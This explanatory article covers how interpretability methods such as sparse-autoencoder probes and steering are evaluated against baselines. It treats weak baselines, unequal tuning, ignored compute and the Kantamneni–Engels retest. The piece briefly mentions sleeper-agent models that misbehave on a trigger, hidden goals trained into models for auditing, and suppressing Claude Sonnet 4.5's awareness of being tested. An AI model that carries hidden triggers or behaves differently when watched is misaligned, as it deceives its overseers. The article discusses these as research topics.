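# Weak baselines, unequal tuning and ignored compute in evaluations of interpretability methods

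## What interpretability methods are reused for, and what a baseline tests

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods read, label or edit the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers developed many of these methods to understand networks, and have since reused them to classify text, change what a model writes, remove knowledge from it, or look for patterns in a large collection of documents. In these practical tasks, they compete with methods that don't try to explain anything. A *baseline* is the competing method that an interpretability method must beat for its result to count. How much a win means depends on which task the researchers picked, how well they chose and tuned the baseline, and whether they counted the compute each method used.

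### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, usually made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's *activations*. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and much interpretability work involves looking for directions in that space that match something a person could name, such as French text or a polite tone.

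A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activation at one layer (often at the last token, because the model has by then processed the whole text) and fits a simple classifier to the saved vectors. This is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of probes that include detecting safety-relevant quantities and catching "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger.

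*Steering* changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. In the simplest version the researcher picks a direction $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activation $x$ at some layer:

$$x' = x + s\,v$$

Here $s$ sets the strength, and a negative $s$ pushes the model away from whatever $v$ stands for. One way to obtain $v$ with little compute is *difference-in-means*, which takes the average activation over a set $P$ of examples that have some property and subtracts the average over a set $N$ of examples that lack it.

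$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

The same vector can serve as a probe, since its dot product with a new activation gives a score. The two sets can be very small. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, describes how Anthropic researchers auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

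### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single entry of the activation vector, a neuron. Single neurons, however, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from a hypothesis about the reason: the network keeps track of more properties of its input ("features") than it has neurons, and so stores them as overlapping directions. On this view each activation is a sum

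$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j$$

in which the $g_j$ are unknown feature directions and only a few of the $a_j$ differ from zero on any one input. Recovering the $g_j$ from a large sample of activations is a problem known as sparse dictionary learning, which researchers had studied since the 1990s.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers $c$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

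$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_k c_k f_k$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*, which has a fixed direction $f_k$ and, on each input, an activation value $c_k$. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues the $f_k$ are simply the rows of $M$, so that encoder and decoder share one matrix; other designs learn two. Training adjusts the matrix and $b$ to minimise

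$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k c_k$$

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. Training uses no labels. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs, for example, keep a fixed number of latents on each input and set the rest to zero.

The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues express it as a ratio to the length of the activation vector, so a ratio of 2 gives 1,024 latents for a model whose activations have 512 entries. The public dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used have up to about a million latents for a single layer. Researchers can't determine the right size from the model alone. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) mentions one problem with larger dictionaries,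 "feature splitting", in which several latents divide up what a person would call one concept.

After training, latents are identified only by number. Researchers mostly name them using *automated interpretation*, in which a language model receives passages on which a latent was active and writes a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". The model then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that the prompts and settings this procedure introduces are likely to affect the final results.

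An *SAE probe* takes the latents' activation values as input instead of the raw activations. Steering with an SAE means adding or removing a latent's direction $f_k$ instead of a difference-in-means vector.

### Why practical tasks became the evidence

SAEs were meant to help reverse-engineer a network's computations, not to classify text. As a step towards that goal, Cunningham and colleagues wanted to break a network into units that a person could analyse in isolation. If the $f_k$ of a trained SAE matched the true $g_j$, the $f_k$ would be those units.

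Nobody has the true $g_j$ of a language model to check against. *SAGE* (2024) describes two ways researchers can work around this, each with a drawback. They can build toy models with features they planted themselves, but the findings may not carry over to real models. Or they can study the few real behaviours whose internal workings they already know in detail, which limits the range of models and tasks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes a partial solution, which is to choose a task, use labels to build a dictionary for it, and measure how close an unsupervised dictionary comes to that one.

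For some years, most work evaluated SAEs by the quantities in their training objective, reconstruction error and sparsity, which are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reviewing its own SAE research, asks what can be concluded about an SAE's abilities from an error that is lower but still above zero. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs advance the understanding of networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. Probing seemed a fair test because, with few or noisy labels, a classifier should be easier to train on a selection of concept-like latents than on thousands of raw numbers. Other researchers tested SAEs on removing spurious correlations from classifiers, separating entangled concepts and *unlearning* (making a model lose specified knowledge). The benchmark SAEBench gathers many such tests.

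However, a method that improves understanding may not improve performance. Even a dictionary that recovered every feature perfectly might lose to an ordinary probe, because the label may not correspond to any small group of the model's features, while the probe can use all of the activation. Losing at classification would then be little evidence about whether SAEs are useful for finding things that nobody had thought to label. But if a method gives no advantage on any task, its users have little evidence for it beyond latents that look plausible. Google DeepMind's team takes the stricter view and would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps on tasks. It adds that a task can test understanding directly, as when one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group, which hasn't been told the goal, tries to find it.

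### What a win can support

A classifier that uses latents as input has to beat other classifiers on the same task, regardless of what its latents reveal about the model. For example, readable latents don't help someone who wants to filter spam unless the task includes reading them.

A comparison might support the claim that a method is useful, that it is more useful than the alternatives, or that it reveals how the model works. To support the first claim, the classifier only has to do its job well enough to be worth having. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish being useful from being competitive, and showing that a method is competitive requires running good alternatives under comparable conditions. A useful method can still be unnecessary if a simpler one does the same job.

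The claim to explain the model needs evidence of another sort. "A useful predictor need not identify a variable the source model uses", write Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of the field. They give a toy case, adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues, that one can check by hand. A model has activations with three entries, and its output is the sum of the second and third:

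$$g(h) = h_2 + h_3, \qquad h_A = (2, 0, 1), \qquad h_B = (0, 0, 0)$$

The output is 1 on input A and 0 on input B, and the difference comes entirely from the third entry. A probe that reads the first entry separates A from B without error, even though the model ignores that entry. Steering can mislead in the same way. Copying A's component along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B changes B's activation to $(1, 1, 0)$ and raises the output to 1, the same as on A. The edit works by raising the second entry, which is zero on both natural inputs, and leaves the third entry unchanged, so a researcher who saw only the successful edit would misidentify the cause of the original difference.

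The same objection applies to a raw probe, which also finds only what correlates with the label. So when an SAE probe is compared with a raw probe, neither score is enough to establish how the model works.

### A spam filter as a worked example

The following example is invented, figures included. A company has 2,000 emails that its staff have marked as spam or legitimate. A researcher runs a language model over them and saves one activation of 4,000 entries per email. An SAE with 32,000 latents encodes each activation. Following the recipe of Kantamneni and colleagues, the researcher computes for every latent the gap between its average value on spam and its average value on legitimate mail,

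$$d_k = \left|\,\overline{c_k}^{\,\text{spam}} - \overline{c_k}^{\,\text{legitimate}}\right|$$

keeps the 16 latents with the largest gaps, and fits a logistic regression to those. The baseline is a logistic regression on the 4,000 raw entries. The SAE probe scores an AUROC of 0.95 and the raw probe 0.93.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raw probe's AUROC of 0.93 means that it scores a random spam email above a random legitimate one 93% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the threshold the company sets for blocking a message.

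Both scores should come from *held-out data*, examples that the researcher used neither to train a method nor to choose its settings. Here the researcher might use 1,200 emails for training and 400 for choosing settings, and hold out the other 400 for the final score. A method's *tuning budget* is the number of settings, prompts, layers or latents that the researcher tries before reporting its score. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of their probing methods.

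### Four defects

The SAE probe leads by 0.02. Any of four defects could produce that lead even if latents were no better than raw activations for catching spam.

The raw probe may have been an *untuned baseline*. With 4,000 weights and only 1,200 training emails, logistic regression can easily memorise accidents of the training set. The standard remedy is to penalise large weights, but the researcher has to choose how strongly. If they accepted the software's default, a better value might have lifted the probe to 0.96 and reversed the result. A default prompt likewise weakens a baseline in which a language model answers a question about each email. "Is this spam?" leaves out what the company counts as spam and gives no examples. The SAE can also be poorly tuned. A sceptic might download one whose training text contained hardly any email, keep 16 latents because an earlier paper did, and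 never try 128.

*Unequal search* can bias the result even when both methods had some tuning. Five layers, three dictionary sizes and four choices for the number of latents make sixty versions of the SAE probe, while the raw probe may have had only six penalty strengths at one layer. If the researcher reports the best score on the same emails used to pick the winner, the method with more versions is more likely to get the higher score by chance. Testing on new held-out emails removes this advantage, but the SAE probe still benefits from having had five layers to choose from. The comparison can favour the raw probe instead if the researcher picks the layer where the raw probe does best and fits the SAE probe only there. At that layer the evidence for spam may be spread across hundreds of latents, so a probe on the whole activation can still detect it but a probe on 16 latents cannot.

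The comparison can also *ignore compute*. Once the language model has run, the raw probe needs 4,000 multiplications per email. The full SAE encoder needs 4,000 × 32,000, or 128 million, and someone first had to train the SAE on millions of activations. The two AUROC figures alone do not show whether spending the same money on labelling more emails would have improved the raw probe by more than 0.02. But a careless estimate can also overstate the SAE's compute. With a ReLU encoder, the filter has to compute only its own 16 latents, which takes 64,000 multiplications, far fewer than the billions that a large language model performs on each token. And if a hundred other projects already use a public dictionary, it makes little sense to attribute all of its training compute to one spam filter.

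A *favourable task* can decide the result of a comparison. If nearly all the spam in the collection announces lottery prizes, and the dictionary has a latent for them, the SAE probe will do very well on this collection but may fail on later spam, such as fake invoices. Sharkey and colleagues warn against cherry-picking tasks in this way. Easy tasks are a milder form of the problem, because when two methods both score 0.99, the result shows little about which is better. But a task with plentiful labels favours the raw probe, which learns only from labels. If customers are complaining about a new fraud that staff cannot yet describe, there are no labels to train a probe on, but a list of the latents unusually active in the complaints might show staff what to look for. A comparison that used only labelled emails would not test this use of the SAE.

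## How unequal tuning produces an apparent win

In the spam example, the SAE probe had sixty versions and the raw probe had six. A short calculation shows how large a lead such a difference can produce when neither method is better.

### The best of n noisy scores

Suppose that every version of both probes has the same true accuracy $\mu$, meaning the share of emails it would classify correctly over an unlimited supply. On a finite set of emails, the measured score misses $\mu$ by chance. The score of version $i$ is

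$$X_i = \mu + s\,Z_i$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher reports the highest of $n$ scores. The highest of $n$ draws lies below $z$ only if all of them do, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw lies below $z$. Differentiating $\Phi(z)^n$ gives the density of the highest draw, and averaging $z$ over that density gives its expected value $e_n$:

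$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le n} X_i\Big] = \mu + s\,e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of a single draw. A single try has $e_1 = 0$, and numerical integration gives $e_n \approx 1.16$ for five tries, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. Going from one try to five therefore raises $e_n$ slightly more than going from five to fifty.

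With 400 emails and a true accuracy of 90%, the noise is $s = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 points. The best of fifty SAE probes will score 90 + 2.25 × 1.5 = 93.4% on average, and the best of five raw probes 91.7%. The SAE probe therefore leads by 1.6 points, even though its true accuracy is the same. If the researcher had tried only one raw probe, the lead would be 3.4 points. Most benchmark scores, including SAEBench's, have no such formula for $s$, so researchers have to estimate it from repeated runs.

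These figures are somewhat high because they assume that the noise in each score is independent. Versions scored on the same 400 emails share much of their noise, because an unusually hard batch lowers all the scores without changing their order. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain shrinks from $s\,e_n$ to $s\,e_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the lead of 1.6 points falls to 0.5. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the gain in a real search by auditing their own program, Orcetra. The program automatically picks and tunes models for tabular data, and it had been choosing its winner on the test set. The inflation grew with the number of candidates $K$ but reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what the standard bound $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ predicts for independent noise.

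### Selected noise and real gains

In the calculation above all settings were equally good. Usually they are not. A middle layer of the model may carry more evidence of spam than the first layer, and a larger dictionary may have a latent that a smaller one lacks. Let the true accuracy of the settings vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $t$, again normally. The researcher still picks the highest measured score, and now two different numbers describe the result:

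$$\text{measured score of the winner} = \mu + e_n\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}$$

$$\text{true accuracy of the winner} = \mu + e_n\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}}$$

Both are averages over many searches. The second follows from the first because, on average, a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of any measured excess over $\mu$ is real and the rest is luck.

With $t = 2$ and $s = 1.5$ points, the SAE probe's fifty settings give a measured accuracy of 95.6% and a true accuracy of 93.6%. The raw probe's five settings give 92.9% and 91.9%. The SAE probe therefore leads by 2.7 points on the emails that the researcher used for choosing settings. On new held-out emails the lead falls to 1.7 points, because 1.0 point of it was due to luck. More fresh data would not remove the remaining lead, since the chosen SAE probe does classify more emails correctly, and a company that deploys it benefits. But it would be a mistake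 to credit the latents. Only a matched tuning budget, with forty-five more tries for the raw probe, would show that the two methods are level, because in this example both draw their settings from the same distribution.

Researchers tend to worry more about luck in selecting settings, which is why textbooks forbid tuning on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much harm this tuning does. They drew 30 random settings per search and picked one winner on validation data and another on test data. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight architectures on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models. Tuning on the test set raised scores significantly on every benchmark. But in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, an image classification benchmark, it gained nothing, almost always because the same setting won on both sets of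 data. For 20 of the 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way. The study is therefore reassuring about luck in selection, but it did not test unequal search, because every model got the same 30 settings.

Zhang and Zhao separated the effects of selecting on test data and of unequal compute in one comparison. At a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had beaten two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57% of 513 datasets. But it had selected on test data and overrun the limit, using a median of 120 seconds to AutoGluon's 62. Zhang and Zhao reran part of the comparison with selection on validation data, an enforced deadline and equal shares of the machine. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from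 59.4% to 34.3%, about what it would be if the three programs were equally good. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 of the 25 percentage points lost, and unequal compute for most of the rest.

### Expected-best-score curves

A single best score hides how many tries went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting a curve instead: the validation score that the best of $n$ random settings would be expected to reach, for every $n$ up to the number of trials $N$ that the researcher ran. The curve needs no further experiments. If $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of the $N$ trials that scored at most $v$, then the best of $n$ draws from those trials scores at most $v$ with probability $\hat{P}(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that it scores strictly less leaves the probability that it scores exactly $v$, so

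$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\Big)$$

At $n = 1$ this is the mean of all trials. As $n$ grows it climbs towards the best score observed.

Two such curves cross when one method is steady and the other is erratic but has a higher peak. Suppose four trials of a raw probe score 84, 85, 85 and 86%, and four trials of an SAE probe score 70, 76, 82 and 92%. (The figures are invented.) The formula gives:

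| Tries | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

The raw probe wins with one or two tries, and the SAE probe wins with three or more. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 86 and 92.

The last row also shows a flaw in the formula. The best of all four SAE trials was 92, yet the estimate for four tries is 88.4, because the formula draws with replacement and can pick the same poor trial twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimator is biased, finds that it tends to underestimate, and derives an unbiased one. Averaging the maximum over every set of $n$ different trials avoids the problem. In the example, this raises the estimate for the SAE probe to 86.0 at two tries, against 85.5 for the raw probe, which moves the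 crossing. The correction hardly matters when $N$ is much larger than $n$.

In real comparisons too, which method scores higher can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression on word counts and a convolutional neural network, on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about ten trials, and the network did above that. They also compared three ways of feeding word representations to a classifier. One was best for budgets under two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third for larger budgets such as ten days.

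*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses 200 search trials for every pairing of algorithm and dataset, and finds that scores on continuous-control tasks level off well before the ranking of the algorithms stabilizes. It suggests 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

### What counts as search in interpretability

Interpretability researchers make many choices that they may not think of as tuning. Anyone who works with activations picks a layer and a way to reduce the activations of a whole text to one vector, by taking the last token, averaging over all tokens, or keeping the largest value of each entry. Researchers who use an SAE also choose the dictionary size, its sparsity, and the number of latents to keep. Those who use steering choose the strength of the edit. When researchers prompt a language model to answer a question directly, each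 change to the prompt's wording or examples is another trial.

Choosing a latent can be the largest search of all. Suppose that none of the 32,000 latents in the spam example has anything to do with spam, and that their scores are independent. On 400 emails, half of them spam, a useless latent's AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The expected maximum of 32,000 draws is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best latent would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on those emails and 0.5 on new ones. A researcher who browses latents while looking at test results and reports only the most striking one has searched thousands of settings on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by choosing latents on the training data, which makes the choice part of fitting the probe.

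### What an equal budget means

Giving each method the same number of trials is the easiest rule to state and check, but methods differ in how many settings they have. If the raw probe can vary only six penalty strengths, most of its sixty trials would be repeats, while the SAE probe in the spam example needs all sixty to try each of its versions once. Much of that imbalance disappears if the researcher lets the raw probe vary every setting the two methods share, including layer and pooling.

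Giving methods equal compute accounts for differences in how much each trial uses. In the sentiment task of Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. One trial of the network therefore takes as long as 25 trials of logistic regression, which also runs on cheaper hardware. Equal compute would shift the point where their results cross far in favour of logistic regression. The disparity can be greater when probes are compared with SAEs. Refitting a logistic regression probe on saved activations takes little compute, whereas trying a new dictionary size requires downloading a published SAE or, if there isn't one, doing a full training run.

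Researcher effort is harder to equalise because researchers rarely record it. Someone who spends a week reading latents and ten minutes writing the competing prompt has run an unequal search, even if both methods had the same number of trials. Dodge and colleagues point out that popular models also benefit from earlier effort, since past users have already narrowed the ranges worth searching, and there may be no way to measure how much that contributed. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and ask researchers to report what they did.

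How much to tune each method probably depends on the claim being tested. A company choosing a spam filter should compare methods at the tuning budget it has. Researchers testing whether latents represent a concept better than raw activations should tune both methods until more trials stop improving the results, even if one method needs more trials than the other.

An unequal comparison can still be informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, since tuning it further would only extend its lead. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method's expected success on a simulated maze task was 65% after one evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. The best of three competitors tuned for the task reached 53%. The result after one evaluation is therefore stronger evidence for the method than the result after 200, although the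 developers also chose the range of settings used for that evaluation.

### Audits from other fields

Papers rarely report enough for readers to work out the tuning budgets, so auditors have had to rerun the comparisons. Dodge and colleagues sampled fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 10% reported the number of tuning trials and 8% reported the ranges searched. The audits below show that a weak baseline can go unnoticed for years. They come from outside interpretability, mostly from fields where the methods have more settings than a linear probe, so the size of their corrections may not carry over.

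*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested the LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, against two newer designs. An automatic tuner set the learning rate, several kinds of regularisation and the split of parameters between parts of the network, using about 1,500 trials for one typical model. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the newer recurrent highway network had a published perplexity of 65.4, against 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size (lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word). After retuning, the LSTM was ahead, with 58.3 against 62.2 for the highway network.

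Picking lucky runs can't explain that reversal. When Melis and colleagues retrained the winning settings from new random starts, the tuner's best validation scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, and they consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. They suspect that the highway network gained less because its developers had already tuned it thoroughly, though they can't rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs.

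In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce 7. They tuned each of several simple baselines, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked, with 35 trials of automatic search. Six of the 7 neural methods often lost to at least one of these baselines. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for a neural method whose original paper had left that baseline out. The seventh method beat all the simple baselines by 10 to 20%, but a tuned linear model nearly matched it. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform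 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

The neural methods mostly kept the settings from their original papers, which their developers had reported as best on the same datasets, so running a new search only for the baselines was less unfair than it might seem. The audit also found that two of the original studies had used test data to choose how long to train, and that one had published a data split that didn't look random.

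Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and its methods differ mainly in the loss function that training minimises. Many papers claimed relative improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss of 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods equally, giving each 50 rounds of automatic search with cross-validation, and then trained each ten times with its best settings. Accuracy hardly rose between the methods of 2006 and those of 2019. When the researchers combined four trained networks, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy of all 14 methods on a dataset of bird images, at 68.1%, and reached 81.8% on a dataset of cars, where the best method reached 85.5%.

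"A Metric Learning Reality Check" traced some of the low baseline figures to a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each batch. That implementation also set the margin in the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers copied the resulting scores instead of rerunning the baselines. Some of those papers also used a stronger network for their own method, so tuning accounts for only part of the exaggeration.

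The problem persists in work on large language models. Developers of new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a model of 100 million parameters made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1 times, which reflects the size of the model as well as the tuning. The developers of one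 optimizer, Soap, had searched separately for the best settings for their baseline, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Giving every optimizer identical settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one. Even with careful tuning, studies disagreed on some rankings. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two AdamW-like optimizers above Muon, but Muon did better than such optimizers in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, which the two groups had set to suit different hardware.

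## Classifying text from activations: a positive result retested against stronger baselines

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels retested a claim of their own, whereas in most of those audits researchers retested methods that other groups had developed. In late 2024 Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes were useful, but they withdrew the claim in February 2025 after testing the probes on more datasets and against stronger baselines.

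### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* as informal notes, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. They trained logistic regressions to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones, using either SAE latents or raw activations from a middle layer. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test prompts came from several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human".

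The team reduced each prompt to a single vector by using either the last token or *max-pooling*, which keeps the largest value that each latent (or raw entry) reaches anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human set, the last token worked better than max-pooling in a small model, and raw activations did slightly better than latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64. On these prompts, latents from a dictionary that the team had trained largely on biology text reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

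Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice where accuracy matters most. Their tests all concerned one topic, and they gave no margins of error, as Kantamneni and Engels later pointed out.

### Over sixty datasets and a favourable verdict

In the post *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!*, Subhash and Josh tried the idea on more than 60 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included spotting spam and hate speech, judging grammar, and identifying the occupations of historical figures. All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

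The researchers didn't expect SAE probes to win when clean data was plentiful, because a linear probe on the raw activations can already learn whatever direction best fits the labels. They hoped for an advantage where a raw probe might overfit. From a dictionary of about a million latents, their SAE probe used the 100 whose activations differed most between classes. They compared it with the best of five baseline methods, usually plain logistic regression.

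Across all datasets and training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, the SAE probe had the higher AUROC in 27% of comparisons. With fewer than 34 training examples, this rose to 35%. The researchers also flipped some labels in training sets of 1,024 examples and compared the SAE probe only with logistic regression. The SAE probe won on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong, and on more than 60% at higher error rates. It had no advantage when one class was rare or when the test data differed in kind from the training data. The researchers concluded in their post that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

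The researchers picked the best of the five baselines by its score on the test data, which favored the baselines. But they also chose the million-latent dictionary because it beat the baselines most often on test data, so both sides benefited somewhat from luck.

The win rates are weak evidence. Two equally good methods that never tied would each win half the time, so a 35% win rate doesn't show that SAE probes are better with scarce data. Subhash and Josh noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes. Small training sets make any probe's score erratic, which would produce both. The test sets added noise too. With 300 test examples, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02, so some narrow wins were probably due to chance.

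### What adding SAE probes gains

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues raised the number of datasets to 113 and the average test set size to 1,945 examples. They included tasks they expected to be hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The five baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), nearest neighbours, the decision-tree method XGBoost, and small neural networks.

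They also replaced the count of wins with a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. For every dataset, they choose the baseline with the best validation AUROC and record its test AUROC. Then they add the SAE probes to the set, choose again on validation data, and record the test AUROC of the new choice. The average change over $D$ datasets is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d \in S} (s_d - b_d)$$

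where $S$ contains the datasets on which validation picks an SAE probe, $s_d$ is that probe's test score, and $b_d$ is the test score of the baseline it displaced. On all other datasets the choice stays the same and the change is zero.

An invented example shows how $\Delta$ can disagree with a count of wins. Suppose an SAE probe is better by 0.02 on three datasets out of ten and worse by 0.03 on the other seven. Users have to decide whether to use it on each dataset before they see the test scores. If they pick it from validation scores on two datasets where it is better and two where it is worse, then $\Delta = (2 \times 0.02 - 2 \times 0.03)/10 = -0.002$. They would be slightly better off without the probe, even though its 30% win rate might suggest keeping it for the three datasets where it is better. A count of wins includes advantages that nobody could have foreseen, and gives a win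 by 0.001 the same weight as a win by 0.1.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder settings:

| Setting | What they varied | How they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
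| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, with changes such as translation | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

They couldn't use the quiver in the last two settings because it relies on validation data that resemble the test data. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation set, and a shifted test set is deliberately different from the validation set.

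One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong for the latents. A single latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. This contrasts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, though the dictionaries, models and tasks all differed. The researchers also removed latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on shifted data for two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more.

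The quiver also has biases. The researchers added six SAE probes to the set (three dictionary sizes, each with 16 or 128 latents), and every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky validation score. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes, so they often selected an SAE probe that had not scored higher in validation. They acknowledge that adding many SAE probes can put the SAE probes at a disadvantage, but report that SAE probes also lost when they compared test scores directly. They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may also have hurt the SAE probes.

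Other choices favoured the SAE probes. The researchers used average test scores on the standard task to choose the dictionary's sparsity and the number of latents to keep. The tuning budgets were close, with ten settings for each of the five baselines and six SAE probes.

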